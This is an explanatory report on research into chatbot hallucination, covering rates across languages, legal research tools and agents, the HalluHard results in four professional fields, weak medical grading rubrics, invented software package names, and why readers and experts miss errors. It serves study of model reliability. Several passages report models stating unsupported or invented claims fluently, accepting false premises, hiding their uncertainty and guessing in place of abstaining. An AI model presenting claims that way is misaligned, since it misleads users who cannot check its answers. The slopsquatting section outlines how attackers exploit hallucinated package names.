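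The largest comparison, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), put more than 51,000 questions in 30 languages to 11 small open models. The researchers trained software to mark hallucinated words by comparing each answer with a Wikipedia article in the same language. Because the software makes mistakes, they corrected its count:

hallucination rate = (precision × words marked) / (recall × all words)

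Precision is the share of marked words that really are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated words that the software finds. If the software marks 100 words out of 1,000 with a precision of 60%, about 60 of them are hallucinated. If its recall is 75%, those 60 are three-quarters of the total, so the estimated total is 80 words, or 8%.

The hallucination rate ranged from 5.8% in Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, to 16.8% in Hebrew. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the amount of text on the web or the number of Wikipedia articles. The models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated words in total, but not a higher proportion.

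This does not show that a Sindhi speaker can trust a chatbot more than a Hebrew speaker can. The questions came from Wikipedia articles in each language, so they left out everything a small Wikipedia doesn't cover. The researchers also had human-checked test data for only five languages, all widely used, and used GPT-4 to produce the rest.

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) found the opposite for English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Hallucination rates were consistently higher in the languages with less text, especially Icelandic, where up to 60% of the smallest model's answers contained at least one hallucination. Larger models generally did better. The two studies used different measures, one the share of words that were wrong and the other the share of answers with any error. The second study also covered only four languages, so its result depends heavily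 on Icelandic. Neither tested the leading chatbots of late 2026, so it is still uncertain how much their accuracy varies by language.

The evidence about regions is more consistent with the rest of the research on rare facts. Badhe and colleagues describe a test in which models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse with important events in places with less online presence, such as sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. They add that models have particular trouble with the history of communities whose records reached the web late or only in part. A question in English about a festival in a small African town may therefore face the same lack of documents as a question in a small language.

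### What clean data would not fix

Chatbots would still hallucinate if every false page were removed from their training data. Kalai and Vempala's lower limit on errors applies even when the data contain no mistakes, and it depends on how many facts appear only once. The models that classified invented microbes also had no false pages about those microbes to learn from.

Cleaning the training data can also make a model less accurate on topics with few sources. If a filter removes three doubtful pages out of five, it may remove true facts that the other two don't contain, leaving the model more gaps to fill by guessing. Accurate text can cause problems too, since training on millions of one-off details made small models worse at storing other facts.

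Chatbots can also give wrong answers when they are working from a correct document. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models the updated text of medical guidelines and tested them on 1,709 revisions. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognised the change in 90.8% of its answers, but only 80.2% were clinically correct and 58.5% fully applied the revision. Even the strongest model had a gap of 20 percentage points between recognising changes and fully applying them. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to prioritise the new evidence, it repeated outdated advice less often and gave more correct answers, but it did not fully apply the revisions significantly more often.

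## How often are chatbots wrong in law, medicine, research and programming, and does web search fix it?

Chatbots make many errors on professional questions, and web search reduces the errors without eliminating them. In a test published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate across four fields was 60% without search and 30% with it. The questions were hard and the grading was strict, so error rates in everyday use are probably lower. Search also changes the kind of error, since a chatbot that searches rarely invents a source but still often misreports what a real one says.

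### Questions about American court cases

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of case law, but it tested models from 2023, so its results are dated. It drew 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts, and asked four models questions such as who wrote the majority opinion and whether the court had upheld the earlier decision. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions with a recorded answer, and a small Llama 2 model on 88%.

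Other questions had no recorded answer, so the researchers asked each one twice and looked for contradictions. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, so the share of contradictions gives a minimum error rate. For questions about a case's central holding (the legal rule it establishes), that minimum was 63%.

The models made the fewest errors about Supreme Court cases and the most about district court cases. Some of that difference comes from the questions, because the citation in each one revealed the level of the court. When asked which court had decided a case, a model had only one possible answer for a Supreme Court case but had to choose among 13 courts of appeals or 94 district courts for the lower levels.

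Comparing Supreme Court cases with each other avoids this problem. Dahl and colleagues ranked them by prominence, using a score based on how cases cite one another. The models had lower error rates on more prominent cases, and for three of the four models the rate fell sharply among the top 10%. Errors were most common for the court's oldest and newest cases, and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. But prominence is an imperfect guide to accuracy, because among the courts of appeals, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

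The models also tended to accept false premises in questions, such as that a judge had dissented in a case when that judge had not. Llama 2 seldom did, but this was often because it denied that the case or the judge existed.

### Legal research tools that look up documents

After lawyers filed court documents citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, legal publishers promoted retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy. In this method, software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the language model with the question. LexisNexis, one of the two main American legal publishers, advertised "hallucination-free" citations.

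*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these products on 202 questions in spring 2024. It counted an answer as hallucinated if the answer contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. The products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval.

Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate and just over one in six hallucinated. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated in a third of its answers. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and every extra statement could be wrong. The third product, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. It searches only articles by the publisher's own lawyers, not cases or statutes.

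Many errors were misreadings of real cases. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Robers v. United States*. In another answer, it said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. It also attributed to a court a position that only the defendant had taken.

Retrieval can find the wrong document, too. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it described a real case that another judge had decided. It probably retrieved that case because one of the parties was called William Luther.

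Law is hard to search because the passage most similar to a question may not be the law that applies. It may come from another state, from the losing side's argument or from a decision that a higher court later overturned. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion with the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case it cited was real and still valid, but it only described the old standard. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, so these rates are also out of date.

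### Legal agents

Newer legal AI systems often work as agents, which plan several steps and use tools such as search before they answer. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 3,414 tasks in Chinese law. It checked the full record of each attempt, including the reasoning and the searches, for 27 kinds of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with at least one error in 89% of attempts, and a small Qwen model did worst, with 99%.

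These figures greatly overstate how often the final answer is wrong. A single slip anywhere in a long record counts towards them, and some of the 27 kinds of slip are omissions or faulty logic rather than hallucinations. The tasks were also unusually hard. For questions with a fixed answer, the researchers kept only those that six other models had failed in all four attempts.

On average, 68% of correct answers followed from reasoning that contained at least one legal error, such as citing the wrong paragraph of a statute or ignoring an exception. The share was between 61% and 78% for every combination, and stronger models did little better. A lawyer who checks only the conclusion may therefore copy a false statement of the law from the reasoning.

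Errors also tended to occur together. Mistakes about deadlines and mistakes about which appeal or remedy was available appeared in the same attempt 2.8 times as often as expected by chance, so a reader who finds one error has reason to check related points.

Most legal tests probably overstate how well chatbots would work for someone without a lawyer. Lou and Shin (2026) point out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal experts have already written the test questions clearly, with the relevant facts included and irrelevant ones removed. People who represent themselves often omit important facts or bury them in a long story. At least one party has no lawyer in about three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts.

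### Four fields, with and without search

HalluHard, the test by Fan and colleagues, compares four professional fields. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the set that Magesh and colleagues compiled. Half of the research questions are about papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half about papers with 5 to 30.

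Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The instructions require the chatbot to cite a source for every factual claim. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues graded a sample of 100 conversations in each field except programming, or at most 1,500 claims per field.

Their software checks whether the cited source exists and matches its description, then whether its text supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming, it searches the whole answer for packages, functions or settings that do not exist. One example is "read_jsonl", a function that does not exist in pandas, a popular package for handling data.

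| | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The first three rows give the share of claims that are wrong. The programming row gives the share of answers with at least one error, so it is not comparable with the others, and the average mixes the two measures.

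Search helped most with research and medicine. It did not help GPT-5.2 with legal questions, possibly because the applicable law is hard to find. The model's legal error rate rose by two percentage points, which could easily be chance, although Claude's fell by 12 points. In programming, search halved GPT-5.2's error rate, but Claude's rose slightly. The better model therefore depends on the field, as it did in AA-Omniscience.

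These models date from 2025, and error rates were already falling quickly. Without reasoning or search, GPT-5 had an average error rate of 71.8%, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, had one of 58.8%. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do better, but how much better is uncertain.

### Unsupported claims are not always false

The 86% error rate on medical guidelines counts unsupported claims, some of which may be true, so it doesn't show how much of a chatbot's medical advice is false. Under the grading rules, a true claim fails if its citation gives the wrong year or page, or if the source supports only part of it. Models without search also had to cite sources from memory, which few users ask them to do. Fan and colleagues did not measure how many of the unsupported claims were false.

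How much a wrong citation matters depends on the reader. In a hypothetical example from Magesh and colleagues, a chatbot correctly states that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The error harms a lawyer who copies the citation into a brief, but not a reader who only wants the answer.

The grading software also makes mistakes. Fan and colleagues compared it with two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims from answers about research. The software agreed with the students 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

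### Real sources, wrong contents

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately. The first column below shows how often a source did not exist or did not match its description. The second can be calculated from their results. With search, for example, 52.6% of GPT-5.2's claims failed: 6.4% had a faulty source, and 46.2% had a correct source that did not support them. The latter group makes up 49% of all claims with a correct source.

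| | Source missing or misdescribed | Unsupported, among claims with a correct source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 66% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 74% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 24% |

When they could search, both models rarely gave a faulty source. A search engine returns the title and address of a page that exists, so the model only has to copy them. To report the contents correctly, it has to open the document, find the right passage and add nothing the passage does not support. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open directly from the search results. A model could therefore cite the right paper without reading the relevant pages and fill in the details from what it learned in training.

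Claude also cited more encyclopedias and fewer research papers than GPT-5.2, which Fan and colleagues think probably explains much of why its error rate was lower. An encyclopedia article is easier to open and summarise correctly, but a specialist may need the detail in the original paper.

### Follow-up questions, reasoning and obscure items

Error rates tended to rise as a conversation went on in the three fields that required citations. Each time a model replies, it receives the whole conversation, including its own mistakes, and may build on them. On the research questions, about 4% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. In programming, error rates tended to fall, because follow-up questions usually narrowed from a whole program to one function or bug.

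Reasoning before answering helped some models much more than others. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's claim error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. More reasoning also led to answers with more claims and sources, so the total number of errors can rise even when a smaller share of claims is wrong.

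A separate part of the study compared obscure things, such as research papers with fewer than 50 citations, with invented ones. It used the same question templates for both and no search. One question was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and another was about which gallery represented "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented one.

The models often abstained on the invented items but guessed on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough traces in the training data for a guess to have a chance of being right, while an invented item leaves none. This fits the experiments on familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The difference also makes asking about an invented paper a poor test of whether a chatbot will guess about an obscure one.

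### Why medical scores can hide serious errors

Accuracy in medicine varies widely with the type of question. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 61 models on 30 medical tests. The average score was 83% on questions about public health, 78% on a widely used set of exam questions, 44% on medical calculations without a calculator and 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions.

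Many of the 61 models were small, so these averages understate what the leading ones can do. But size made less difference on the hardest questions: large open models averaged about 29% on MedXpertQA, and the smallest ones about 15%. The scores measure accuracy rather than hallucination, and an expert-level question may require difficult reasoning as well as rare knowledge. Extra training on medicine helped, and some medical models outscored much larger general ones.

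Longer answers are harder to grade. Tests such as OpenAI's HealthBench use a rubric, a checklist of things an answer should include or avoid. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these checklists detect dangerous errors. They took answers from OpenAI's o3, had another model plant one error in each, such as a wrong dose or a missed reason not to give a drug, and graded the original and altered versions with the same checklist. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, assessed 117 of the pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

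The researchers measured how well the checklists told the two versions apart:

discrimination = share of pairs in which the original scored higher + ½ × share of ties

A checklist that always preferred the original answer would score 1, and one that chose at random would score 0.5. Ties count as half, so if the original won 40% of the time, lost 20% and tied 40%, the score would be 0.6. HealthBench scored 0.599, and a version for professionals scored close to 0.5. Ties were the most common outcome. In one illustration, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored almost the same as the safe original.

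The weakness comes from writing the checklist in advance. The people who write it can anticipate that an answer might fail to send someone with chest pain to hospital, but they cannot list every wrong number that a chatbot might add. A high score therefore shows that an answer covers the expected points, but the rest of it may still be unsafe. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment does not show how often chatbots make such errors.

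Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against web pages, using pairs that the checklist had scored equally. This caught about 78% of the planted errors, excluding omissions, which the method was not designed to find. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and without expert review, nobody can tell how many of those flags were real errors.

### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a chatbot invents a package name, the installation usually fails. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can publish malicious software under a name that chatbots tend to invent. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

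In 2024 Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and found that an average of 5.2% of the software packages named by commercial models, and 21.7% of those named by open ones, did not exist. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same almost 40,000 questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named were fabricated.

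Open models seem to have caught up, although the retest included only one, DeepSeek V3.2, which had a rate of 4.8%. Commercial models have hardly improved. The lowest rate in 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5's, was almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's in 2024.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, about half of which differ from a real package's name by one character. One possible cause is that tutorials in their shared training data refer to packages by informal names. Attackers have so far used few of the fabricated names. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of 2,282 fabricated names, at least one of them with malicious software. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware.

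A test can easily overstate hallucination. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, but these fell by about a fifth once the count excluded, among other things, correct code in which a package's name differs from the name used to install it.

These rates are far below the 16% to 32% for programming in HalluHard, partly because the two tests count different things. Churilov counted package names, and the answers contained fewer than one each on average. HalluHard also checks functions and their settings, and a single error fails the whole answer. If an answer contains n names and each has an independent chance e of being wrong, then

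chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With ten names and a 3% chance of error for each, 26% of answers would contain an error.

HalluHard also includes questions about less common programming languages. GPT-5 made errors in 29% of its answers about Python, one of the best-documented languages, compared with 62% for Elixir and 63% for Scala. Nearly every model did best on Python. The gap was smaller for stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which made errors in 20% of its answers about Python, 23% for Elixir and 29% for Scala.

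The models in Churilov's test worked without search. A coding agent that looked up each package before installing it would catch most invented package names, but this check could fail if an attacker had already registered the name.

### What web search changes

Search works very well on short questions whose answers are easy to find online. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and search correctly answered 95.1% of the questions in the SimpleQA test. That is close to the highest possible score, because the test itself contains errors.

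Search also reduces the differences between models. Google tested several models with and without it, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the results for three from 2025.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns use different sets of questions, so they do not show exactly how much search helped each model. But the gap between the best and worst of the three models was 46 percentage points without search and 11 with it, which suggests that stored knowledge matters much less when a model can look things up.

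When a chatbot relies on search, its accuracy depends less on whether it knows the answer and more on whether a good source exists, whether the search finds it and whether the model reads it correctly. As a rough calculation,

chance of a well-supported answer = P(source exists) × P(found, if it exists) × P(read correctly, if found)

If a good source existed for 90% of questions, the search found it 90% of the time, and the model then read it correctly 90% of the time, search would produce a correct answer to 73% of questions. If a good source existed for only 60% of questions on an obscure topic, that figure would fall to 49%, even with equally good searching and reading. These numbers are invented, and a model can still answer correctly from stored knowledge when the search fails. But they illustrate why search can help less on a thinly documented topic, where pages are scarce both on the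 web and in the training data.

Each step can fail separately. A new legal question may have no source that settles it. The search for Judge Wilgarten found a real but irrelevant case, and Westlaw's tool had the right case, *Robers*, but reversed its meaning. A better search engine would help with irrelevant results, but not with missing sources or misread cases.

What a model learned in training can also interfere with its use of search results. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a general legal rule with an exception. The training data may contain far more text about the rule than about the exception, so a model may apply the rule even when the search has found a document describing the exception.

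## Why are the errors hard to spot without expert knowledge?

Careful reading is a poor way to tell whether a chatbot's answer is true. In experiments with 301 people, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Experts know more about what an answer should contain, but they also miss errors in their own fields, especially invented references and wrong details in otherwise accurate text.

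### False statements are as fluent as true ones

People often judge what someone knows by how they talk about it. A student who has not done the reading tends to hesitate or be vague. A chatbot rarely gives such clues, because it can write a fluent sentence even when it lacks the relevant fact. It may have assigned a low probability to a name it wrote, but the reader does not see that probability.

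In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers could judge a model's uncertainty from what it wrote. They had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice exam questions and a version of GPT-4o answer trivia questions, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answers. Each participant then read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

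The researchers scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

score = chance that a random right answer received more confidence than a random wrong one

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

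The models therefore had useful information about which answers to doubt, but little of it came across in their explanations.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The study's design may exaggerate this, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally guess too high. But that doesn't explain why readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

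In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. People trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with no explanation least. They judged the answers no better with the extra text, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why explanations sound so sure. People who rate answers during post-training tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so models learn to write them. A model also writes its explanation after it commits to an answer, and the most likely continuation is text that supports it.

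Readers trusted an answer much less when it began with words such as "I am not sure". In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, they judged the answers more accurately. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because readers who know an answer is doubtful may still not know the right one. Across the exam-question experiments, readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

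The models in these experiments are out of date, and current chatbots may express uncertainty more often. The participants also had to judge without looking anything up, so the results only measure how well people can judge from reading alone.

### A wrong detail among right ones

A false statement is harder to notice when most of the text around it is true. *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, describes an appeal in which a lawyer's papers contained 23 fake citations. The lawyer told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. If that figure was right, a judge who looked up a few citations would probably have found only real cases.

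A chatbot's errors tend to resemble the facts they replace. A model that lacks a name or a date usually produces one that is typical for the context. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on aircraft noise. When an expert asked about "BVI noise", the model expanded the abbreviation to "Boundary Value Problem", a real term in mathematics, and built a consistent explanation on it. The correct expansion was "Blade Vortex Interaction", a kind of noise that rotor blades make. A reader who did not already know the term would have had little reason to doubt the explanation.

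Invented references also follow expected patterns. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports that they disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent. A well-known name makes a reference look more credible because readers expect to see it among sources on the subject.

People who judge an answer by its general quality will miss such errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. About two-thirds of the chatbot users said they had encountered hallucinations, and 58% of that group described poor content as the main sign. Another 14% of users did not know whether they had encountered any. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

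References can make errors harder to spot. Ryser and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people trusted answers more when they included references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones. Trust typically fell once people checked the references.

### Trust carried over from familiar subjects

Most people can judge a chatbot only on subjects they know. These are often well documented, so the chatbot does well on them. Suppose that a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time on someone's familiar subjects and 30% of the time on an obscure one. The chance that the person sees no errors in n familiar questions is

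(1 − 0.02)ⁿ

With 20 questions, 67% of such users would start asking about the obscure subject without having seen the chatbot make a mistake. The error rates are invented, but the tests of popular and unpopular facts did find a gap between familiar and obscure subjects.

Whether people carry their trust in a chatbot from one subject to another depends on how similar the subjects seem. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected almost 19,000 examples in which participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left it unchanged.

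Participants did change their estimates when the questions seemed related, and this sometimes misled them. Llama 2 correctly tracked the positions of soccer players who swapped places in one question. Participants who saw this became more confident that it would answer a very similar question, which it got wrong. In another case, its correct answer to a calculation in economics raised their confidence in its arithmetic, and it then failed a basic sum.

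A user who has tested a chatbot on cooking may therefore be no more inclined to trust it on tax law. Misplaced trust is probably a greater risk within a single field such as medicine, where correct answers about a common disease may make a chatbot seem reliable on a rare one. This is an inference, because Vafa and colleagues did not measure how well documented the topics of their questions were.

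They also calculated how well people's expectations would match eight models, using a program trained to predict those expectations. If b is a person's confidence that an answer will be right, the person earns

- b if the answer is right
- α × (1 − b) if the answer is wrong

A larger α gives more weight to misplaced trust. GPT-4 scored best at α = 1, which suits someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, but worst at α = 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can induce false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence is thin, since the eight scores at α = 99 ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392.

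In a 2024 *Nature* study of several families of models, now outdated, Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues found that asking only easy questions did not protect users from undetected errors. The models made fewer errors on questions that people found easy, but at every level of difficulty they made some errors, and people could not be relied on to spot them. Larger models with more post-training avoided fewer questions than earlier ones and more often gave a plausible wrong answer instead. People who checked the answers frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions.

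Some people become more careful after experiencing errors. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 31% of users reported a significant loss of trust because of hallucinations and 20% a slight loss. The other 49% said their trust had not changed, but some of them had been sceptical from the start. One participant would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas they knew nothing about, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions.

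People sometimes trust a false answer because they already believe it. Lou and Shin argue that people who go to court without a lawyer are particularly at risk. They may start with a popular misconception about the law, and a chatbot that agrees with it will seem more credible. They are also less able than a lawyer to notice the chatbot's errors.

### Searching does not replace training

On difficult subjects, even careful readers often can't find the right answer by looking it up. The best evidence comes from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions. Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question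 on average. With four options per question, guessing would give 25%.

The basic science behind such questions is on the web, but someone untrained may not know which terms to search for, which of two similar pages applies, or how to combine information from different pages. Anyone checking a chatbot's answer in an unfamiliar field faces the same problems.

Ordinary checking is easier than GPQA suggests, because its question writers aimed for questions that a web search would not answer. Many claims in a chatbot's answer, such as a date or a capital city, take seconds to look up. Expert training also has limits, since the experts' score rose only to 74% even after Rein and colleagues set aside clear mistakes that the experts later recognised.

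### Experts miss errors too

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested scientists on the subject they should know best, their own papers. Ten NASA researchers with 10 to 45 years of experience each chose three papers they had written and asked 12 questions about them. A small open model, Mixtral 8x7B, answered using passages that software had retrieved from the papers.

In two-hour sessions, the scientists first read the answers and said aloud what was wrong with them. They then went through the answers again with a list of questions about particular types of error. The table shows how many of the ten scientists raised each one.

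| | Noticed unaided | Noticed with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Main point missing | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

(The second column appears to count only errors that the scientist had not already raised.)

The scientists were good at noticing when an answer misunderstood their work, but only one noticed invented details in citations without help. That scientist happened to see mistakes in their own name. With the list, eight more found such errors according to the paper's table, although its text names only five.

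In an earlier stage of the project, the model cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. Finding such simple errors doesn't take decades of research experience, but someone has to check the citations, and the scientists were concentrating on the scientific content.

The study has no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the answers a second time. It also doesn't report how many errors each scientist could have found. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but that might not make readers more alert to the remaining ones.

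Doctors missed errors in a task closer to everyday work. In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues reported a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors replied to patients' messages using AI-written drafts. The researchers had planted errors in four of the 18 drafts. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. They were working in their own field, so they probably missed many of the errors through inattention or misplaced trust rather than ignorance.

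People who consider themselves knowledgeable about a topic can also struggle to spot errors. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% with those who rated it lower. Both groups' confidence in GPT-3.5 differed from its accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, and there was no evidence that the first group was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Few of these people had specialist training, so the result concerns perceived rather than actual expertise.

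Invented references also get past authors, reviewers and editors. Yin checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimates that the papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 hallucinated citations. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial that the editors of a higher education journal helped write. At least nine of its 31 references either cited articles that do not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors.

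### Invented cases in court

The best-known examples of professionals failing to notice fabrications come from court cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers submitted a document that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers supplied supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

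The details come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 decisions by 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported a total of 2,334 by 23 November.

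Lawyers account for a large minority of the American cases. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 1,492 entries from the United States. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 and lawyers for 587. These figures do not show that people representing themselves make the mistake more often, because they are so common in American courts.

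New cases seem to be getting less common. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and considers the total small. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions.

The database can include only errors that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many others went unchallenged. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to find a fake case, but they do not always find it. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which the opposing lawyers learned of the fabricated citations only after the court had demanded an explanation. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, the court asked lawyers to be more diligent about reporting such errors, because unreported errors might persist and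 affect the outcome of a case.

### Does it exist, and does it support the claim?

Some errors take only a search to find, while others require the reader to understand the subject.

| Error | What the reader has to ask | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case or paper | Does it exist? | A search in a suitable database |
| Invented quotation | Do these words appear in the source? | The full text |
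| Misreported source | Does it support the claim? | Reading and understanding the source |
| Answer to a different question | Is this what I asked? | Enough knowledge to see the difference |
| Omission | What is missing? | Knowledge of the source or the field |

Readers can detect an invented court case without expert knowledge. *Bryan Garner on Words* calls *Mata v. Avianca* the easy case for this reason. Anyone with access to a legal database could have found the problem in minutes, without knowing airline law. Searches are less conclusive on thinly documented topics, because a real but obscure paper may also be missing from the databases a reader can use.

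Misreported sources are harder to spot than invented ones. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case passes a search in KeyCite, a tool for checking legal citations, even if it does not support the claim. Someone who skims the case may also miss the error, because the case often concerns a related area of law. To catch the error, a reader has to understand what the court decided and what it only discussed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) similarly distinguishes plainly fake cases or quotations from the trickier misstatements of real ones.

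Lawyers sometimes delete invented quotations or cases but leave the claims attached to them. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose court filing contained invented quotations from real cases. When he learned of this, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct what the filing said about the cases. He headed a subcommittee on AI at his firm, which had given more than 200 employees training. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, according to Vaquill, a lawyer's side deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The court ruled that this was not a correction.

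This distinction matters more as chatbots improve. When the models in HalluHard could search the web, they seldom got the source itself wrong on research questions, so most of their remaining errors were ones that a simple search wouldn't reveal.

An answer can mislead even when every statement in it is true. One of the NASA scientists asked how diffractive optics, which bend light using fine surface patterns, are made. The model described their properties and uses instead. The scientist said none of this was wrong, but it did not answer the question. Another asked about the results of an experiment and got an accurate description of its design goals. Checking each statement against the paper would not have revealed either problem.

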